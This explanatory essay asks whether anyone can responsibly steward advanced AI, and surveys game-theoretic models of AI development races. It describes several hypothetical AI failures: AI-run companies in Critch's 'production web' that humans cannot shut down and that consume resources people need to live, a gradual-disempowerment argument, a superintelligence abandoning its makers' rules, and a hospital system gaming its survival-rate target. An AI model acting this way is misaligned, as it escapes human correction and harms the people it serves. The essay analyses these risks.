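# The "no adults in the room" problem: can advanced AI have a responsible steward?

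## What a responsible steward would be, and why people say there is none

The "no adults in the room" problem is the claim that nobody competent and trustworthy is in charge of developing advanced AI, and that this endangers humanity as much as the technical difficulty of making such AI safe. Most people who make this claim expect AI to surpass humans in general ability, perhaps soon. They disagree more about the remedy. Some want a careful developer to build such AI first and use it to keep everyone else safe, some want governments to take charge, and others think that developing it with nobody in charge is still better than not developing it.

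The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the claim at the end of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". The bomb stands for the intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in machine intelligence that might begin once machines are good enough to improve machines. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), a reader's selection, quotes the comparison almost in full. A single child who found a bomb could put it down gently, back out of the room and fetch an adult. In Bostrom's comparison there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button". They can't escape, because the blast would reach everywhere, and there is no "grown-up in sight" to help them.

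Safety in this picture depends on every holder of a trigger holding back, so the good sense of the average holder matters little. If a hundred people could each set off the explosion, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of refraining over the next ten years, the chance that all of them would refrain is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With five people it is about 95 per cent. These figures are invented, and real decisions are not independent, since a frightening accident or a rival's success could make everyone more or less cautious at once. But the example shows how Bostrom could consider the chance of universal restraint "almost negligible" while still thinking that most people are sensible.

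He did not conclude that all was lost. He wrote that the explosion might be many decades off, and he warned against fanaticism. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to the last chapter, lists what he wanted done in the meantime: a search for considerations that could overturn existing plans, a base of capable supporters and informed donors, technical work on safety, and better practice among AI researchers. These steps amount to developing responsible stewards, since there are none to call on.

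### Superintelligence, alignment and coordination failure

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because it excels at only one thing. Bostrom sometimes compares people with gorillas, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Both are primates, but people dominate the planet while gorillas are close to extinction. What happens to gorillas now depends largely on what people want. The fear is that what happens to people would similarly depend on the goals of a superintelligence.

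Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend. If a hospital tells a system to raise its survival rate, and the system does so by steering the sickest patients to other hospitals, the hospital has an alignment problem. Whether the designers' intentions are good is a separate question, since a system perfectly aligned with a dictator would reliably serve the dictatorship. Calum Chace, who otherwise welcomed Bostrom's book, also doubted that alignment would last. He could not see why a mind that lived for aeons and thought millions of times faster than its makers would keep following the rules they had installed.

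A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. Two fishing fleets that share a bay would both do better if both fished less, but each has reason to fish hard while it doubts that the other will hold back, so the stock collapses. Companies that build AI could be in the same position if each would gladly spend another year on testing, provided the others did too. Bostrom's "little idiot" is a different problem, because somebody who presses the button out of curiosity does not want the cautious outcome, and an agreement among cautious people does not bind him.

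### Four tests

The adult in the metaphor would be a steward for advanced AI, meaning a person, body or system that understands the danger, can decide how development proceeds, can make the decision hold for everyone, and deserves to be trusted with that power. Bostrom's book suggests that humanity lacks more than one of these qualities. He imagined a singleton, his term for a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own rule. He argued that a wise singleton could reach a very good future from humanity's present level of technology. Because natural threats to survival are small over the relevant period, it could postpone machine intelligence, synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology while it improved its education and collective decisions and reviewed its options at length. Bostrom wrote, ironically, that humanity differs "merely" in being "neither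 a singleton nor in the relevant sense wise". Unity would give a steward the power to decide and enforce, but it would still need wisdom to understand the danger and deserve trust.

Understanding the danger includes knowing when it is near, which is hard. In the years after the book appeared, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer whom *Superintelligence 29* quotes at length that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, and he saw no productive way to begin. Many engineers agreed. If Ng was right, AI did not need a steward yet. One participant in the reading group answered that overpopulation on Mars would be obvious, whereas the moment when work on AI safety becomes possible might pass unnoticed or come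 too late to help. Bostrom's own timing was also imperfect. He wrote that programs might beat the human world champion at the board game Go in about a decade, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, less than two years after the book came out.

Asking an expert would not be enough for a steward either. *The Problem*, a policy document that argues for strong government action, cites two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field. Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10 per cent. In April 2024 he said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 per cent. The two estimates may measure slightly different things, since only the first has a time limit. A government deciding whether to delay for a year would still want to know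 which one to act on.

To pass the remaining tests, a steward must be able to decide, which requires a procedure that reaches an answer while the answer still matters. It must be able to bind everyone who could build dangerous AI, which may mean a handful of organisations if the work needs enormous computing power, or a great many if it gets cheap. It must also deserve trust, which means having decent aims and keeping them once it has the power to ignore other people.

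A body can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, an honest, independent panel of the world's best AI researchers might conclude that a planned system is too dangerous to train, and publish its reasons. The company could still train it. Such a panel would understand the danger and nobody would doubt its motives, but it would have no authority to make the decision and no means of enforcing one.

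A powerful state could license laboratories, seize data centres and put pressure on its allies, but its leaders may not understand what that authority is needed for. If they see AI only as a kind of advanced weapon, they might order the laboratories to go faster, or ban a few alarming consumer products while leaving alone the research that could start an intelligence explosion.

A capable company has the opposite difficulty. It can understand a danger and decide to stop, but its decision binds only itself. Suppose a frontier developer, one of the firms that build the most capable models of their time, has the best safety staff in the industry and stops development after a frightening test result. If its nearest rival is six months behind and does not stop, the pause gains perhaps six months. After that, the company has less influence than before over what the leading systems are like.

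Trust is the test that becomes harder to pass when a steward passes the others. Suppose the same company builds an aligned superintelligence first and can now prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. It understands the problem, can make decisions, and can bind the world to them. The outcome then depends on what its directors want and whether anyone could correct them, which has become very hard to do. The same concern arose in 1946, when the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to give up its nuclear monopoly to an international agency under the United Nations. The permanent members of the Security Council would have surrendered their vetoes in nuclear matters so that no great power could shield itself from punishment. As Bostrom tells it, Stalin refused because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Giving up the veto would have made the agency's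 decisions binding, but to him it also meant that others would control the agency.

### What the adults would know

A 2025 forum post, *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, describes the character of someone who might fill the role that the four tests define. The post grew out of a retreat session that Lizka Vaintrob ran with Owen Cotton-Barratt on which questions people need to answer soon for the transition to advanced AI to go well. Its "adults" are adults as children imagine them: calm, level-headed, slow to react, and not much bothered about how they look or whether they get to be the hero. Imagining such people is partly meant to correct for fear, since a frightened person who badly wants to contribute may ask different questions from a calm one.

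Such adults would know which traits the transition selects for, in AI systems and in people. They would look for the broad conditions that many different paths tend towards, and rely less on detailed predictions that fail if one step is wrong. They would have a grounded sense of how others are likely to behave, such as whether the American government tends to panic or China tends to follow through on threats, and they would get it largely by talking to the people concerned. They would know which actions are hard to reverse and mostly avoid them, but would soberly take one if it were needed to prevent something worse.

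The post's fourth, less expected item is that adults would know when to take a leap of faith, meaning to act on the outcome they think is right and trust others to follow. One of its examples is slowing down in the hope that rivals will too. This is a bolder claim than it looks, because the frightened company in the case above took that leap and nobody followed. The post claims only that the leap is right in some scenarios, and that adults would be able to tell which ones.

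Finally, adults would know which questions they can safely leave to AI systems and which need human reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would bring a quick succession of decisions that are hard to undo, about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rest on AI, claims to resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. It also argues that people cannot always leave these decisions to future AI. If so, a steward needs more of a plan than aligning AI systems and then asking them what to do.

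Most of this list concerns understanding, some of it concerns how to decide, and almost none concerns authority. The post expressly leaves for later the question of what the adults would do, but two readers took it up. One held that adults assume most of their plans will fail and keep a dozen layers of backup. As an example, he predicted that developers would race to build advanced AI first, and that being careful would slow them down (90 per cent); that coordination would break down (90); that better systems for coordinating would turn up but nobody would adopt them by default (85); and that any new system would have to start small or go unadopted too (80). He concluded that coordination systems should be proved on a small scale and then enlarged. If each figure is conditional on the ones before it, the probability that all four predictions hold is about 55 per cent, so by his own numbers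 this plan fits roughly half of the possible futures. The other reader thought adults would not build a potential replacement for the human race until they were as sure as possible of doing it right. He then conceded that several factions were already racing, and that what an adult should do in such a world was a separate question.

### From disappointment to a choice of three courses

Some of the complaint's force comes from disillusion more than from argument. Someone who learned about superintelligence in the 2000s might well have assumed that the leaders of governments and large firms were wise and had a plan for everything. That person then watched those leaders muddle through the covid pandemic and concluded that they would handle AI no better.

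The inference conflates two complaints. One is that the people in charge are foolish or self-seeking. The other is that nobody is in charge, however good the people are. Better leaders would resolve the first complaint but might do little about the second, since a hundred wise people who could each trigger a catastrophe would still have to trust one another. A world government would put someone in charge, but it could make the problem of bad leaders much worse.

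A low opinion of civilisation does not settle what to do about AI, either. Roko Mijic is a long-standing member of the community around LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. His position is summarised in the notes to a recorded debate, *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* (2025), by the host, Shapira, who belongs to the campaign group PauseAI and disagrees with him. According to the summary, Mijic thinks that alignment is easy, that the chaos and fighting that come with building superintelligence are still a serious near-term threat to human survival, and that humanity's course without AI is worse. On this view, the lack of adults is a reason to go on, because the people who would mismanage AI are mismanaging everything else too. The argument depends on the claim that the course without AI is worse. Bostrom's remark that natural threats are small does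 not refute that claim, since the dangers may be human-made, and Bostrom's patient world had a singleton to contain those.

If there is no steward, people seem to have three options. They can try to produce one technically, by building aligned AI first and letting it or its owners secure the world. They can try to produce one politically, by creating institutions able to govern AI. Or they can go on without one and accept the danger. Most writers argue for one option without endorsing this division. *The Problem* fits the political option, since it holds that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. Mijic's comparison of risks is an argument for going on without a steward.

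People dispute whether the three courses are the only ones possible. They are not mutually exclusive, and a government might well pursue the first two together; people also disagree about whether success in either would be enough without the other. A more basic objection is that the scheme assumes safety needs somebody in charge. One participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book complained that the book dismissed in a few pages the idea of a stable ecosystem of AIs that evolve in competition with one another. Such a world would have no steward, and defenders of the idea would have to show that competition among the AIs, or among their makers, can be made to favour care.

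## How competition raises the danger even when every competitor fears it

Competition to build advanced AI becomes a race that discourages care when coming first is worth a great deal and taking care slows developers down. Every developer in such a race may fear the technology and wish that everyone would slow down, yet hurry anyway. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers two simple accounts of how this happens. They call for different remedies, so it matters which one fits AI.

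### A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause for safety work or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each of the four possible outcomes is for one of them. The rival's situation is the same.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. A developer should pause if sure that the rival will pause, since 4 is better than 3, and race if sure that the rival will race, since 2 is better than 0. If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pausing is better only when p is above 2/3. If each developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will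 pause, both will race and get 2, although both wanted the 4 from pausing together and neither wanted to race while the other paused.

If racing while the rival pauses is instead worth 5, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market, racing is better whatever the rival does. A developer gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival pauses, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept silent. Again both developers race and get 2 when they could have had 4. But trust no longer helps, because a developer gains by racing even when certain that the rival will pause.

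Both games end in a coordination failure. In the stag hunt, enough assurance that the other side will cooperate would prevent it. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever races or making the winner share the prize.

### Which game the developers are playing

Whether countries that fear a catastrophe will race anyway depends on how the advantage of coming first compares with the danger that hurrying creates. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, puts this comparison into a formula. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to build AI that can replace people at most cognitive work receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If either country accelerates, both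 lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual caution is stable and the game is a stag hunt. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 but not when c is 3.

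The two countries could still both accelerate. Once one does, both bear the risk anyway, and the other only reduces its chance at the prize by being cautious. With these payoffs, caution is worthwhile when the probability that the rival will be cautious exceeds the gain divided by c. This threshold is two thirds when c is 3, but only a tenth when c is 20. In this model, a greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes cooperation much easier to begin.

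A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the same idea as a probability of losing control. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it alone, that side either wins or loses control, which ruins everyone. Racing against a rival who has paused is then a bad bet, and mutual restraint makes sense, once the chance of ruin exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad ruin is. The threshold is 10 per cent if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if the two are equal in size. One reader objected that leaders may value winning more than this suggests, because a quickly built superintelligence could let them live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age.

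The post answers Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that even two governments that took safety seriously would not keep an agreement, because being months behind could mean being behind permanently. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, because it concerns a rival who has paused. But Aschenbrenner's worry still matters, because the worse it is to lose, the more each side needs to trust the other to pause. For example, the chance of ruin might be 20 per cent, and ruin might be nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to the rival is only as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better choice when the probability that the rival will pause is above 44 per cent. If losing is as bad as ruin, that probability must be above 80 per cent. Both cases are stag hunts, but two wary governments might well fail to cooperate in the second. Much then depends on verification,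 the means by which each side checks on the other.

Other writers also doubt that the prisoner's dilemma describes the AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma and argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, players who start in a prisoner's dilemma may be able to cooperate once the game includes accumulating existential risks. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer.

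### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would help companies escape such a trap. They define cooperation as each company maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, while remaining free to compete in everything else. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less from cooperating alone, gain less from cheating, and lose more if everyone cheats.

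Each of these conditions except trust corresponds to a number in the stag hunt above. Raising the 4 to 5 makes mutual cooperation more valuable, and raising the 0 to 1 protects a company that pauses alone. Cutting the 3 to 2 reduces the reward for cheating, and cutting the 2 to 1 makes a general race less attractive. Any one of these changes lowers the trust a company needs from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the lone cooperator's payoff by one point or lowering the payoff of a general race by one point achieves nothing, since racing remains the better choice in every case. Askell and colleagues note more generally that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but many that solve a stag hunt would not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

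They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not abandon safety. They find it most plausible that regulators, courts and customers penalise drug companies for their failures. They suspect that these pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. An industry can sometimes create such pressure itself. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

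Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate tomorrow. But Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of very advanced AI may end the game. In their repeated model of two countries, such AI may appear in any round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from lesser progress. When it is unlikely to appear soon, those returns can be enough to keep both cautious. As its arrival becomes more likely in each round, the threat of later punishment deters less. If the prize outweighs the risk, cooperation therefore weakens as the systems become most dangerous.

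*Who's Driving?* (2025) describes a more hopeful mechanism, in which shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part. With suitable arrangements, cooperating could become the better choice whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, the payoff for pausing alone would have to rise from 0 to more than 2, so the shared work would have to be very useful even to a developer whose main rival stayed out. The paper also argues that the fight for control could itself cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds AI capable of general work.

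### "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers choose how careful to be, so a model in which they can only pause or race cannot show how far their standards would fall. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

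A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a small gain if capabilities range up to 10 but a decisive one if they range only up to 0.1. The teams settle in a Nash equilibrium, where no team would want to change its choice if the others kept theirs.

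The reasoning is easiest to follow when everyone's capability is public. Suppose there are two teams and the leader is ahead by D (Armstrong and colleagues write Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing safety below s − D. Its payoff would then be almost s − D, since its AI would work with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore does better by undercutting only if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

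With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 at e = 1, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At e = 0.4 it chooses 0.5, and the chance is 50 per cent. At e = 0.2 it can be completely safe. The leader's skill and the difficulty of the technology are the same in all three cases, but the follower would risk more to stop the leader from winning when e is higher. At e = 1 the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would accept almost any chance of disaster to win. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions until the follower could overtake it only by taking none.

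The other two information conditions need a different calculation, because a team cannot see how far ahead or behind it is. When no team knows any capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each such gain is worth se, the value of winning instead of letting a rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), again capped at 1. When each team knows only its own capability x, the same reasoning gives s = x/(en − e + 1), with the same cap. Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

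| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities increases the danger in the model, which surprised the three researchers. A team that knows nothing chooses one level of precaution for every situation it might be in, but a team that knows it is weak, or a leader that sees a rival close behind, has a specific reason to take risks. Ignorance is always safest, though making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, e = 0.2 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 35 per cent when all capabilities are public and 72 per cent when each team knows only its own.

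Adding teams also usually raises the danger, as the table shows. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the general rule with a later model, in which splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching their goal is negative.

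Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it would help to merge teams, build trust between them, and favour lines of research in which recklessness gains little. They were less sure about secrecy. It might reduce the temptation to neglect safety, but it could also destroy the trust an agreement would depend on.

The teams in the 2013 model choose a level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. If the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Knowing a rival's position is dangerous when a team can only use that knowledge to decide how reckless to be, but it helps to deter cheating when the team can also respond by speeding up. Developers who release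 one model after another are closer to the second situation, so the 2013 result about information is weak evidence for keeping capabilities secret.

### Whether a greater danger slows the race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the most capable AI stays within what that research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, restraint is the only equilibrium. The firms care only about profit, so this restraint requires no public spirit. It is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or the firms give more weight to future profits.

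*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Suppose that deploying an advanced AI costs 1, that it has an even chance of being safe, and that whoever deploys first takes the entire benefit. If it is unsafe, both sides are ruined, whoever deployed it. Deploying first is then better than letting the rival do so whenever a safe AI would be worth more than 2. The size of the loss from ruin doesn't affect this comparison, because it is the same whoever deploys. But deploying has a positive expected value only if a safe AI is worth more than 12 when ruin means a loss of 10, or more than 102 when it means a loss of 100. Tan calls the range between 2 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the loss from ruin increases.

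The conclusions differ because they rest on different comparisons. Tan compares deploying now with watching the rival deploy an equally dangerous system, which means considering only the right-hand column of the stag hunt's payoffs. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time but is fixed at the moment of choice, so neither side can make the outcome safer by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can hold back while safety research catches up. Tan argues that the RAND model describes the time before a race, and that once a race is under way, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may be true of the last weeks before a deployment, but over several years a developer's restraint is more likely to change what its rivals do and how safe the eventual system is. When restraint can have those effects, greater danger is a reason for caution.

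Tan also shows how fear can speed up a race. Suppose a developer believes that its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 per cent chance. If ruin means a loss of 100, getting there first seems to prevent an expected loss of 5, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The developer would then accept the deployment cost of 1 even for an AI with no commercial value. Its rival may be making the same calculation with the percentages reversed. Both would be hurrying because they feared a catastrophe, and greater fear would give them more reason to hurry.

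Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such competition might speed up AI development. In his illustrative model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if a common rule, chosen to serve their joint interests, set the share of computing power each could use to make AI more capable. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopted the slower pace, the others would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would be lost.

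These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce a race of that speed. The size of the improvement also depends on an assumed rate of learning about safety. The model separates two reasons for going too fast: each laboratory wants the prize, and each ignores the danger to the others. In the 75 per cent scenario, removing the contest for the prize before addressing the second reason closes more than nine tenths of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. In a scenario that starts from 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent.

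### When only some competitors believe in the danger

All these models leave out a great deal. They treat a country or company as a single decision-maker, and most consider only one kind of harm, a disaster caused by the winner's system, which excludes harms from many AI systems acting at once. They also generally assume that being first is an advantage, though Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers to a market often do better because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. If that were true of AI, competitors would have much less reason to race.

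The results depend most on the assumption that the competitors agree about the danger, and in particular that they all believe losing control would ruin the winner too. In the RAND model, the two countries have the same information and see the same risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams all know exactly how likely their precautions are to fail. There is some evidence that leaders of real companies share the fear. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is not zero. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, the stag hunt begins at exactly 10 per cent, so leaders whose estimates differ by a few points could be playing different games.

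One such difference is enough to undo cooperation. Suppose that one developer has the payoffs of the stag hunt, while its rival thinks the danger exaggerated and values racing alone at 5. The rival will race whatever the first developer does. The first developer knows this, so it expects 0 from pausing and 2 from racing, and it races too, although it is right about the danger and would have paused with a partner who agreed. It will also race if it wrongly believes that its rival is a sceptic and puts the chance of the rival pausing below two thirds.

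## Whether coordination or technical difficulty is the main cause

In most models of the AI race, hurrying is dangerous because safe AI takes time to build. If alignment were quick and easy, a race would mainly determine who built advanced AI first. A hard alignment problem would cause little more than a long delay if every developer could agree to wait. The danger seems to require both a difficult technical problem and competitors who won't wait for its solution, but people who worry about AI have long disagreed about which is the main cause.

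### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued that coordination is important in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system being the cause. In one, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and technology companies turn it into business-management software. The software analyzes a firm's cash flows and internal messages, recommends decisions, and soon directs the staff. Firms that rely on it heavily outcompete those that don't. Before long, highly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities trade with one another and with new robotic manufacturers, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

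These companies retire their human workers on generous terms and sell goods very cheaply. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Antitrust law offers little help, because it is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies have the wrong objectives, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

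Critch retells the story with different details, and humanity dies out each time. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on who takes which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone may wander off or someone else take the lead, but the group still arrives. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away. Similarly, fixing one company's AI would not stop the production web, because competition would push other companies into its place.

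Critch recommended both aligning AI systems, by giving them strong preferences against human extinction, and reducing the pressure to compete. He called both "arguably necessary". One admirer of his essay thought its weak point was the assumption that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method, because large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. They expected that more detailed stories could answer most of these objections.

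### "Gradual Disempowerment", premise by premise

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed a similar worry into an argument with six premises. The argument does not require any AI to seize power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

The argument's first premise is that economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well today but are not guaranteed to keep doing so. The second is that people keep these systems aligned with their preferences both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and workers spend that money on what they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order.

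The third premise is that both kinds of influence weaken as the systems come to need people less. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't depend on taxing them. This is evidence of a tendency, though there are exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even the richest oil state needs human officials and police, so there is no historical example of a state that could do without people altogether.

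The fourth premise is that where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. Companies already test different versions of online content to find the most addictive, and AI could find psychological weaknesses much faster. The fifth is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. Suppose automation ends most wages, and the government supports everyone by taxing AI profits. People can still buy food, but they now rely for income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

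The last premise is that if all these systems drift together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. This premise needs the most support. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. The first five premises give reasons to expect the loss, but they don't show that people could never recover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and surveillance could remove protest and revolution as last resorts, and that countries that held back on AI might become weaker than those that did not.

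*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, is more hopeful about recovery. A slow process gives people time to understand it, and if it threatened everyone, the powerful would also have strong reason to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted AI progress. A ten-year pause would give voters and courts much more time to adapt.

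If this argument is right, alignment alone is not enough, because the economy as a whole could stop serving people even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as limits on AI ownership of assets, would reduce growth in the countries that adopted them, so they would work much better if many countries adopted them together.

### Yudkowsky's technical problem

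Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, took the other side in a September 2021 online discussion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When a participant asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties, he said technical. He argued that even a handful of well-coordinated projects, or major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war, could not prevent somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months or two years later.

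The participant objected that this sounded like a very large-scale coordination problem, since humanity could choose not to build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been considering a humanity with a telepathic hive mind. "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination," he wrote, "we have a technical problem."

Yudkowsky expected AGI to spread. DeepMind might build it first and use it carefully, and a second careful company might have it a year later. Within another two years, it would reach less careful companies, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal from one another, and one of them would run it at full power. To prevent that, the first developer would need an AI capable of a pivotal act, and he thought aligning such a powerful system in the time available was too hard. He imagined national security officials acting as "grownups in the room" and persuading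 foreign counterparts that running stolen AGI code was as bad as launching nuclear missiles. But he thought even this would save nobody without progress on alignment.

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the words "remotely plausible". He takes the likely level of coordination as fixed and asks what else would have to change. If one instead takes the likely rate of technical progress as fixed, humanity has a coordination problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes roughly this approach. It shares much of Yudkowsky's technical pessimism and says researchers have an extremely limited understanding of how frontier systems work and what goals they develop. It concludes that humanity needs the ability to restrict AI development, which would probably take substantial coordination. The same belief about alignment can therefore support either priority, depending on what one thinks people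 can change. Yudkowsky later added, at Critch's prompting, that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible won't try.

### Christiano's reply to Critch

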